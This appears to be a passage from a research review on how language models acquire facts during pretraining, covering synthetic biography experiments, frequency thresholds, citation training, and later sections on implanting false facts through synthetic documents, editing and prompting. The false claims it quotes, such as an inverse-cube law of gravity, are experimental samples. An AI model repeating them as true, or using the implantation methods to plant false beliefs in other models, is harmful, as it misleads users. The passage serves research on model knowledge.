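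This failure is compatible with perfect memorization because pretraining and questions give the model different clues. When it reads the fixed-order biography, it learns to predict the employer from everything that comes before it:

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

A question supplies only the name, so the model needs $p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$. If the text before the employer is always the same, the model can reduce its loss to almost nothing by tying the employer to any part of that text, not necessarily the name. Shuffling the attributes removes this shortcut, because then only the name always comes before the employer.

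Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this explanation with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal state at a given point in the text. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five shuffled rewordings of each biography, a probe could recover almost every attribute before any of them appeared in the text.

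Documents about other people can also make the facts about one person easier to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled rewordings of their biography, to a corpus in which everyone else had one shuffled biography. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding Wikipedia articles and books to the bioR biographies instead did not have this effect. An answer key for fact tracing would list only the person's own biography, but the model rarely answered correctly without the celebrities' biographies.

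### Learning facts and questions together

Questions can also replace varied wording if the model sees them early enough. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people. It answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography, with its facts in a fixed order. The model first learned facts from the questions, which made up 80% of the training text, and only later connected them to the biographies.

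Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues found a similar gap in models already pretrained on real text (*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, 2025). They taught three models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, facts about 10,000 invented people. Models trained on biographies and questions together were over 38 points more accurate on new questions than models trained on the biographies first and the questions afterward. Both groups learned the biographies and the practice questions, so they differed in retrieval.

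To see why, they compared a model's internal state just before it produced an attribute in a biography with its state just before it answered a question about the same attribute. Recall usually worked if the two states were similar enough. For one attribute, they were similar enough for 76% of people after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. The gradients of the two tasks also pointed in similar directions throughout mixed training but not in two-stage training. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) similarly suggests that its own recipe may work because generated questions teach a model to use the knowledge it stores.

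This could also affect attribution. After two-stage training, TracIn might give a biography a low score for a question because their gradients are poorly aligned, even though the biography is the only source of the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients at a single layer's internal state instead of across all parameters, so their result does not establish whether this would happen.

### A plateau before the facts

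Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow learning over time. They removed the link between employer and work city, and repeated the name in every sentence. They wrote 25 templates per attribute and held back five for each person, so that a model could not pass the test by memorizing sentences. They calculated the best loss a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals. With 800 possible birth cities, for example, this loss is $\ln 800 \approx 6.7$.

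Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge level. The loss then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The pattern held across learning rates, batch sizes and models of 44 to 400 million parameters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports similar stages in another synthetic corpus.

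Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention, the part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. To learn that a name goes with a city, the model has to pass the error it made on the city back to the name. Until its attention connects the two, the error spreads over irrelevant words. They tested this by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns taken from a model that had already left the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

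Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau. The researchers drew the $i$-th person with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone is equally likely at $\alpha = 0$ and larger values concentrate training on fewer people. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, but the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed distribution they compared.

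As soon as the model began to learn, it also began to hallucinate, making confident, wrong predictions about people it had never read about, although it was less confident than about people in its training data. Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in repaired only part of the loss. Since attention hardly changed, Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts overwrote stored associations.

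The collapse was sharper than the forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw after injecting passages into OLMo's pretraining, probably because the training text changed more abruptly. This suggests that when a test injects facts by fine-tuning, the model is losing old knowledge at the same time. Facts injected late also arrive after the attention patterns for recall have formed, whereas a natural fact may have first arrived before then.

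### Biographies in a sea of web text

Most studies of this type train on biographies alone. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed them with web text and varied the share of biographies, $r$. Each biography had a new order and newly chosen templates every time it appeared, which gave the model the variety that makes extraction possible.

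Accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up a large enough share of the training tokens, then rose sharply. A model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies had near-zero accuracy up to a share of 25% and began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Even when the smaller model's training at a 20% share was extended to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, it recalled almost none of them.

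Gaber and colleagues' small model needed only a few hundred exposures, perhaps because they came as often as once every 7 million tokens, compared with once every 170 million here.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a question of how a model spends limited capacity. Suppose that it can store $M$ bits, and that its loss on web text falls with capacity as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above). One more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by

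$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-\alpha-1}$$

One more bit spent on biographies lowers it by $rp$, where $p$ is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. A model that minimizes its total loss ignores the biographies until $rp$ is the larger of the two. If biographies are a small share of the corpus, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is therefore

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

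Their experiments gave an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model 100 times larger could learn facts about 200 times rarer. Gu and colleagues observed a learnability threshold directly, whereas Chang and colleagues had to extrapolate theirs from short-term forgetting. Gu and colleagues also trained for a long time, so too little training is unlikely to explain the threshold they saw.

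They also looked for thresholds in real knowledge. They measured how popular a Wikipedia subject had to be before a model reliably answered questions about it. In three families of open models, this threshold generally fell as the models grew, though at different rates. They also continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, because each remaining fact came up more often. They warn that thresholds may be less visible in mixed real text, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

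Researchers who fine-tune a model on a small set of invented facts work far above any such threshold. Their results apply to natural facts common enough for the model to learn, and may reveal little about how it treats rare ones.

### Teaching a model to cite

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to cite its own sources, whereas attribution methods examine a model from outside. Their corpus, BioCite, rearranges bioS facts into 100,000 documents. Each document combines facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in exactly one document, so every question has a single correct source. A document's identifier joins the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

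Khalifa and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on documents with identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the identifier as part of the answer, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model cited poorly if the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. They suspect that the model tied the identifier to the document as a whole, so it could not recall the identifier from an individual fact. This resembles the failure of the fixed-order biographies.

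With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those. It also needed each document's sentences presented in several orders. Copying a fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. The model's top ten identifiers for two people with the same surname overlapped by only 8% on average, so it was not simply guessing from surnames.

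Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested the method on less orderly documents. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents. On both the scientific papers and RepliQA, the larger model's citation precision was 2.5% when the identifier was repeated after each fact and 2.4% when it came at the end. The researchers attribute the difference from previous results to the rigid structure of the earlier synthetic data. Since the method also failed on RepliQA, whose facts are invented, the cause seems to be the ordinary prose rather than the presence of real facts.

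Huang and colleagues got much better results by generating seven times as much extra text, which restated the facts in varied ways and trained the model to go from source to fact and from fact to source. Precision rose to 32.6% on the scientific papers and 24.4% on RepliQA. On questions about Wikipedia, a model with no such training reached 20% precision, because it had memorized many titles and could often guess one from the subject of the question.

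A learned citation is evidence that the cited document entails a fact, but not that the document influenced the model. The model probably knew many of the Wikipedia facts before it saw any identifiers, so it may not have learned them from the documents it learned to cite.

### Where real text departs from the design

Attributes in the real world are rarely independent. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave invented people surnames that determined some of their attributes with a probability from 0 to 1. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on these profiles and taught them to answer "I don't know" about people not in the profiles. As the correlation grew stronger, models of every size refused less often, recalled fewer facts about people they had read about, and produced hallucinations that were harder to detect. The link between knowledge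 and hallucination therefore still holds when attributes are correlated, and it gets worse, while extraction still works but less well. In existing models, including GPT-5, they found that confidence rose with how often the subjects of the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia article, even when the answer was wrong. Correlations also complicate fact tracing, because a model can correctly infer a natural fact from a surname without using any document about the person.

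Real facts also imply one another. The only such dependency in bioS is that the employer determines the work city. When a model was trained on five rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, a probe at the start of a biography recovered the first token of the employer for 98% of people but that of the work city for only 59%. The model had partly stored the city under the company. Shuffling the sentences removed the difference, so varied text still helps when facts have at least this simple dependency.

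Models are much worse at inferences they have to make themselves. In a companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model to state everyone's birth month perfectly, but it could not say whether the month was even-numbered unless it first wrote the month down. It almost never named a person correctly from their attributes, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar trouble in 2023 and 2024. An answer key that lists only documents stating a fact outright may therefore be fairly safe for models of that period, but none of these studies deletes a document that states a fact while keeping others that imply it.

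The assumption of unique names matters most for extraction, which works because the model attaches every attribute to a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 real names shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and found that models merge facts about different people into one biography. More varied text would probably not fix this, since a question that gives only the name does not identify the person. The closest test in synthetic biographies is *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which gives 1,000 of its 2,000 people contradictory biographies, making the training text much like that for two people with the same name.

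Researchers have tested the assumption of uniform frequency most thoroughly. The three phases still appear when frequencies are uneven, although the plateau changes length, and Gu and colleagues found their power law in a corpus where some people appeared much more often than others. Frequencies in real text vary over a far wider range than in either experiment.

Model size affects each finding differently. Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar extraction failures with a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 million people, as did Zhang and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter model trained in two stages. None of these studies tested the plateau above 400 million parameters. Gu and colleagues found abrupt thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but their theory predicts that the threshold frequency keeps falling as models grow. A commercial model may therefore easily learn a fact that a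 small model never learns, and Gu and colleagues caution against using small models to predict what larger ones will learn from a given mixture.

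## How natural facts are learned from real corpora

Researchers who inject a fact choose how often it appears in training. For a natural fact, they have to count the occurrences, which they can do only if they have the training corpus. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the OLMo models, whose developers published their training data, and from small models that academic groups trained on Wikipedia.

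### Frequency and recall in OLMo

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts through the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They asked the model about each fact in 12 languages, testing checkpoints up to step 400,000, by which point it had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. They measured a fact's frequency as the number of documents in the corpus that contain the names of both its subject and its object.

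Recall of a fact rose with the logarithm of its frequency, and at step 400,000 the correlation was 0.93. The model either recalls a fact or does not, so a correlation this high must have been calculated over groups of facts with similar frequencies. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but reached 0.95 by step 30,000, after about 125 billion tokens. Accuracy in English was about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose after that.

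Frequency predicts less well whether the model will recall any single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalls roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it recalls every fact would be almost as accurate. In French the best cutoff was 19 documents, with an accuracy of 64%.

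The kind of answer also affects how early a model learns a fact. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 160 simple facts. The model first reached 80% accuracy at about training step 25,000 on a group of facts whose answers are mostly places, and at about step 70,000 on facts whose answers are people. The researchers think this is because the corpus contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to tell apart.

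### What a count of shared names misses

Searching for documents that contain both names in a fact returns some that don't state the fact, since a document can name both France and Paris without mentioning capitals. It also misses some that do, because a document may refer to the Buffalo Bills only as "the team". Searching for every alias recovers some of these but adds new errors, since "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal.

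In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how large these errors are. They annotated English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, with an identifier for each entity mentioned. The annotations come from the links that Wikipedia's editors add, a program that matches names to entities by their context, and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. When the researchers searched for passages about an entity by its identifier, a language model judged more than 97% of the results correct. When they searched for the entity's exact name, the share of correct results fell to 84% as the search returned more passages. It fell to 27% when the search included aliases and ignored capital letters.

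They also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on this corpus and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for frequency. The annotations still do not record whether a passage states the relation between the subject and the answer.

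Even a perfect count of the passages that mention both entities in a fact would not determine whether a model recalls it. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 models about symmetric relations, such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. The same documents name both brothers in either case, but the models recognized such facts more often when the better-known entity came first. The difference disappeared when both entities were common in the corpus.

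Counts should also cover only the data the model had been trained on by the checkpoint under test, as they do in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). Liu and colleagues instead used totals for the whole corpus at every checkpoint. By step 5,000 the model had been trained on about 20 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total by step 400,000, so many of the rarer facts had probably not yet appeared in its training data. This may partly explain why the early correlations were weak.

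### Learning and forgetting by interval

The LMEnt annotations show which entities appear at each training step. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. At each test, they took the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together since the previous test, and counted how many the model had learned or forgotten in that time.

The model learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Summed over the intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared 1 to 10 times. It learned the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Learning peaked at different times for different relations, such as between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion.

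This late peak may differ from the early plateau in OLMo because the two studies tested different facts. Most of Liu and colleagues' facts are common in English text, whereas most PopQA questions are about rare ones. Liu and colleagues also stopped at step 400,000 of a run of about 650,000 steps, so they would have missed any gain at the end. A low learning rate could help a model retain rare facts because each step overwrites less of what it has stored. Chang, Park and colleagues found that models forgot injected passages more slowly at a lower learning rate, which fits this explanation.

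### How many encounters a fact needs

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that name both its subject and its object, including by alias. To test a fact, they wrote out a full statement for each possible answer and checked whether the model gave the correct one the highest probability. The best model, with 360 million parameters, was right on 33% of the facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences and 85% of the others.

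The researchers doubted that there is a single point at which a model has learned a fact, so they fitted a smooth curve. With their fitted values, the probability of a correct answer after $x$ sentences is

$$P(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A model with a higher $\alpha$ learns more from the same number of sentences. For the best model, $\alpha$ was 0.120, which gives 12% with no sentences, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The 12% with no sentences covers lucky guesses, mentions the count missed and facts the model inferred from other facts.

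The curve is too low for frequent facts and would not reach 85% until a fact had appeared in about 2.5 million sentences. The accuracies imply that only about 3% of the questions concern facts that appear in 1,024 sentences or more, so those questions had little effect on the fit.

Larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently better on frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their study, larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts. Differences between the tests may explain this. The LMEnt models had to produce the answer, which probably requires seeing a fact more often than choosing the answer from a list does, so the benefit of size would appear at higher frequencies.

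### Entities that appear once

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent entities with entities whose names appear exactly once in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the corpus, and chance accuracy was 25%.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
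| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

A model can beat chance by guessing, as some did in *FictionalQA*, so a score of 53.6% does not mean that the model learned half of these facts from one reading. A fair baseline would be the model's score on similar questions about entities that never appear in the corpus. Ye and colleagues instead use unseen questions about later news events, and for the main results they removed every question that any of the models answered correctly. They also acknowledge that exact string matching can miss paraphrased mentions, so some entities "seen once" may have appeared more often under other names.

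Ye and colleagues argue that the models store many rare facts that they fail to retrieve. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the 7-billion-parameter model's internal state whether its answer was correct. The classifier scored 84% for entities seen once and 82% for frequent ones. This shows that the state carries information about correctness, but not that it contains the answer. Prompting provides more direct evidence, since five worked examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy on entities seen once from 54% to 63%.

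*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier models. The share of facts the models had stored differed by only about 5 percentage points between the most and least popular fifths, but the gap in recall was much larger. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on one biography per person is an extreme case of this difference between storage and recall.

### Natural and injected curves side by side

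None of these studies counted how often injected and natural facts each appeared in a model's training and then tested the model on both in the same way. The results below come from different models, corpora and tests.

| Study | Kind of fact | Model size | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | Injected | 360 million | Multiple choice | 34% with no exposure, 96% at the highest exposures |
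| Christoph and colleagues | Natural | 360 million | Choice among full statements | 33% below 1,024 sentences, 85% above |
| Ye and colleagues | Natural | 7 billion | Multiple choice | 54% for entities seen once, 87% for frequent ones |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Injected | 1.5 billion | Produce the answer | 25% after roughly 20,000 paraphrases |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Natural | Up to 1 billion | Produce the answer | 66% for entities that often appear together, 7% overall |

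The two most comparable models are Gaber and colleagues' small model and Christoph and colleagues' best one, which are the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text. After 1,000 encounters, the injected facts were near their ceiling of 96%, while the fitted curve for natural facts gives 62%. Some of this gap probably comes from overcounting encounters with the natural facts. The tests also differ, so this comparison cannot show how much faster a model learns an injected fact.

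The text around an injected fact strongly affects how many exposures a model needs to learn it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares models trained with 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on inserted biographies. The two versions presumably differ most on facts that they have only partly learned. By the end of training, the largest difference was at 2 to 4 exposures in a synthetic corpus and at 32 exposures in natural web text, so biographies seem to need about ten times as many exposures when ordinary text surrounds them. In web text, the largest difference had been at 64 to 128 exposures for most of the run. Its move to 32 suggests that the models could learn rarer facts as the learning rate fell, as in LMEnt. This is a matched comparison of two corpora, but it includes no natural facts.

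Studies of natural facts provide much less evidence about wording. Allen-Zhu and Li increased the number of rewordings and saw extraction improve, but none of the studies above counted the different wordings of a natural fact. The closest measurement is in LMEnt. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or description. This is only a correlation. If explicit naming does help learning, a model may learn more per encounter from Chang, Park and colleagues' injected passages, which avoid pronouns, than from ordinary articles.

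The measurements of forgetting are not comparable. Chang, Park and colleagues measured how fast a gain fades when the passage does not come back. Gottesman and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if it had appeared again in the same interval, so they measured forgetting that happened despite repeated exposure. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) used a third design, continuing the pretraining of finished models on documents about real entities. The models briefly improved on frequent entities and then got worse, and they learned almost nothing about rare ones. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the loss stayed low.

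Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, come closest to using the same test for both kinds of fact. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts and tested whether the models could produce each answer and whether they could judge a proposed answer. The models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged production more than judgement. The researchers then gave the same two tasks to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Judgement again came first, and both abilities appeared earlier for topics that people write about more. However, the researchers had to use topic and date as stand-ins for how often each natural fact appeared in the models' training data.

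Natural facts also seem to benefit more from related knowledge than injected facts do. Liu and colleagues found many facts that the model recalled in a language where they were rare, apparently because it had learned them in English, while Gaber and colleagues' injected facts hardly transferred between English and Arabic. But the natural transfers were mostly in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, or between languages that spell a name alike. A model can guess a continent fairly often, and when two languages share a spelling, the count for one includes documents in the other. To separate transfer from guessing, researchers would have to remove the English documents and retrain.

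Natural and injected facts show similar patterns in how popularity relates to learning. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models. This resembles Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer injected facts, but topic frequency is a much looser measure than fact frequency.

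## Novel facts and facts that contradict what the model knows

Chang, Park and colleagues injected novel facts, so OLMo never had to replace an old answer with a new one. Other researchers inject contradictory facts, for example by swapping one real entity for another in a true sentence. A novel fact and a contradictory fact can start at the same probability and gain the same amount from training, yet the model may give the injected answer for the novel fact and keep its old answer for the contradictory one.

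### What a rival answer changes

Suppose researchers inject two facts into a model by training it on documents that say the capital of Velmora, an invented country, is Tessin and the capital of France is Rome. Before this training, the model gives each injected answer a probability of 0.001. For Velmora, it spreads the rest over hundreds of names, the most likely of which gets 0.02. For France, it gives Paris 0.97. The training multiplies the odds of each injected answer by 200.

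| | Velmora (novel) | France (contradictory) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected answer, before | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Strongest rival, before | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Injected answer, after | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Strongest rival, after | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Likeliest answer, after | Tessin | Paris |

A test that tracks only the probability of the injected answer, like the one Chang, Park and colleagues used, would give both facts the same score. But to become the most likely answer, Tessin needs a 20-fold rise in probability relative to its strongest rival, and Rome needs a 970-fold rise.

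Later training adds to the difference. Ordinary text never mentions Velmora, so the model forgets that fact only as a side effect of learning other things. Ordinary text does mention Paris. A model computes a raw score $z$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. When it trains on a page that gives Paris as the capital, the slope of the loss with respect to Rome's score is

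$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{\text{Paris}})}{\partial z_{\text{Rome}}} = p_{\text{Rome}}$$

Each such page therefore lowers Rome's score in proportion to Rome's current probability. Before the injection that probability was 0.001, and pages about Paris hardly changed the model, which is saturation. Afterwards it is 0.17, so the same pages lower Rome's score about 170 times as much. This happens only if later training includes such pages, which are common in a pretraining corpus but usually absent from a fine-tuning set.

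### The Outlandish experiments

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested how long a model retains text that clashes with common knowledge. They wrote five such facts, each two sentences long. In one, mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each fact has four or five keywords, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet", and at least 200 rewordings that keep them. For comparison, they wrote an ordinary passage that uses the same keywords sensibly and a version with the fact's words scrambled. They called the collection Outlandish.

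They inserted these passages while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on general instructions. Each batch held two examples, and an injected passage replaced one of them. After the last insertion, the researchers tracked how many keywords the model still predicted correctly and its perplexity on them. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss. It is 1 if the model gives every keyword a probability of 1, and 1,000 if it gives each one a probability of 0.001.

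The model forgot quickly at first, and then the forgetting levelled off. Even after only 10 presentations of a contradictory fact, the model still predicted some of its keywords 10,000 steps later. One presentation in every 1,200 batches was enough for perfect prediction. The model lost the mundane and jumbled passages much sooner. The researchers conclude that a model remembers text best when the text's novelty falls in a "sweet spot" between total consistency and total randomness, and compare this to human memory for surprising events.

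They also compared the parameter changes from training on a contradictory fact with those from the later training on instructions. The two sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, so the later training hardly disturbed the fact. They measured this only for contradictory facts, so it does not explain why the model forgot the other passages sooner.

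The paper's abstract gives the lifetime of these memories as tens of thousands of steps, but the experiments follow a fact for about 10,000 steps after its last presentation. With two examples per batch, that is 20,000 short instructions, probably less text than one of Chang, Park and colleagues' steps. The instructions don't contradict injected facts such as mammals having come from Uranus. These facts also have no single strong competing answer like Paris, since ordinary pages don't name a vehicle on which mammals reached Earth. The facts contradict common knowledge, but their probabilities behave more like those of novel facts.

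### Surprise and spill-over

The contradictory facts also affected unrelated answers, which the researchers call priming. After learning about the space toilet, the model used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The mundane and jumbled passages caused much less priming.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied priming with a much larger version of Outlandish. It has 1,320 passages in 11 categories, from plain truths to random words, and each passage contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion". They trained a model on one passage at a time, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, and then gave it unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The priming score of a passage is the average factor by which the keyword's probability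 rose across those openings:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening}_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening}_j)}\right]$$

The best predictor of this score was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its passage before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. The pattern held in three families of models and appeared after only three presentations in a test with spaced repeats. The researchers then rewrote 48 of the strongest passages to lead up to the keyword more gradually, making the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in two other models, so surprise seems to cause priming.

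By this measure, the facts about Velmora and France are equally surprising and should spill over to a similar degree. Priming therefore seems to be a risk for novel facts as well as contradictory ones, although the study did not compare the two directly. The study also did not repeat the test of how long facts last, so the "sweet spot" still depends on the original five.

### How deeply a model adopts a false fact

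Predicting the keywords of a passage is weak evidence that a model treats its content as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether implanted facts behave like knowledge from pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The facts fall into four categories of plausibility, ranging roughly from novel facts to facts that strongly contradict what the model knows.

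| Category | Example | Opposing text in earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None about the event |
| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science, repeated everywhere |

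The researchers compared three methods of implanting a fact:

- Prompting places a persuasive statement of the fact in the model's instructions. Another model wrote 20 versions, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing rewrites selected parameters directly to link a subject to a new object. The researchers first broke each story into single-sentence claims.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. Each fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

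They tested what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, meaning whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. For example, a model that has learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most facts, while mechanistic editing mostly failed.

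The second is robustness, meaning whether the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except for some egregious facts. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched positions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

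In the third test, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. It usually classified facts implanted by prompting or documents as true and the original facts as false. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each new probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. For facts implanted through documents, the probes missed all the false events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it, but detected the subtle and egregious false facts.

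By this test, only the most plausible implanted facts look like genuine knowledge. But a probe can also pick up a quirk of the documents. The researchers found that the harder probe relied partly on signs of how normal or surprising a statement is, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do. The results for events after the cutoff also need care, because the researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which these had not happened. The model already favoured many of those versions before they were implanted.

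Across the 24 facts, the best predictor of success was how the original model split its probability between the true and false options in a multiple-choice question. This split explained about 60% of the variation in most tests. It is similar to the margin between Rome and Paris, whereas the raw probability of a keyword, which predicts priming, doesn't compare the keyword with alternative answers.

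The studies may seem to disagree because they measured different things. Absurd claims lasted longest in Outlandish, which measured recall of wording. The least plausible claims were the most fragile and needed the most documents in Slocum and colleagues' later tests, which measured whether the model applied and defended a claim. A model may easily memorize a sentence about gravity and still reject what it states.

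Estimates of how much text it takes to change a model's answer vary. Models usually adopted a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Layer of Truth*, a study of continued pretraining on text with planted falsehoods, reports that existing beliefs flip after minimal exposure. The changes also don't always generalize. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. These are contested issues, which may be harder to turn into behaviour than a simple fact such as an oven temperature.

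As in the synthetic biographies, variety mattered. With the total held at 40,000 documents, more varied documents greatly improved generality but hardly affected answers to direct questions. The implanted facts also carried over from English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, unlike Gaber and colleagues' injected facts. This could be because Llama had already learned to relate these languages before it was trained on the documents, or because it is about ten times larger than Gaber and colleagues' largest model.

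### False facts with true counterparts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, built a bank of 10,280 false facts in the same four categories and paired each with a true counterpart. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many of these facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked space in the prompt before each document. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the marked space with falsehood. At test time, they inserted a false fact the model had not been trained on.

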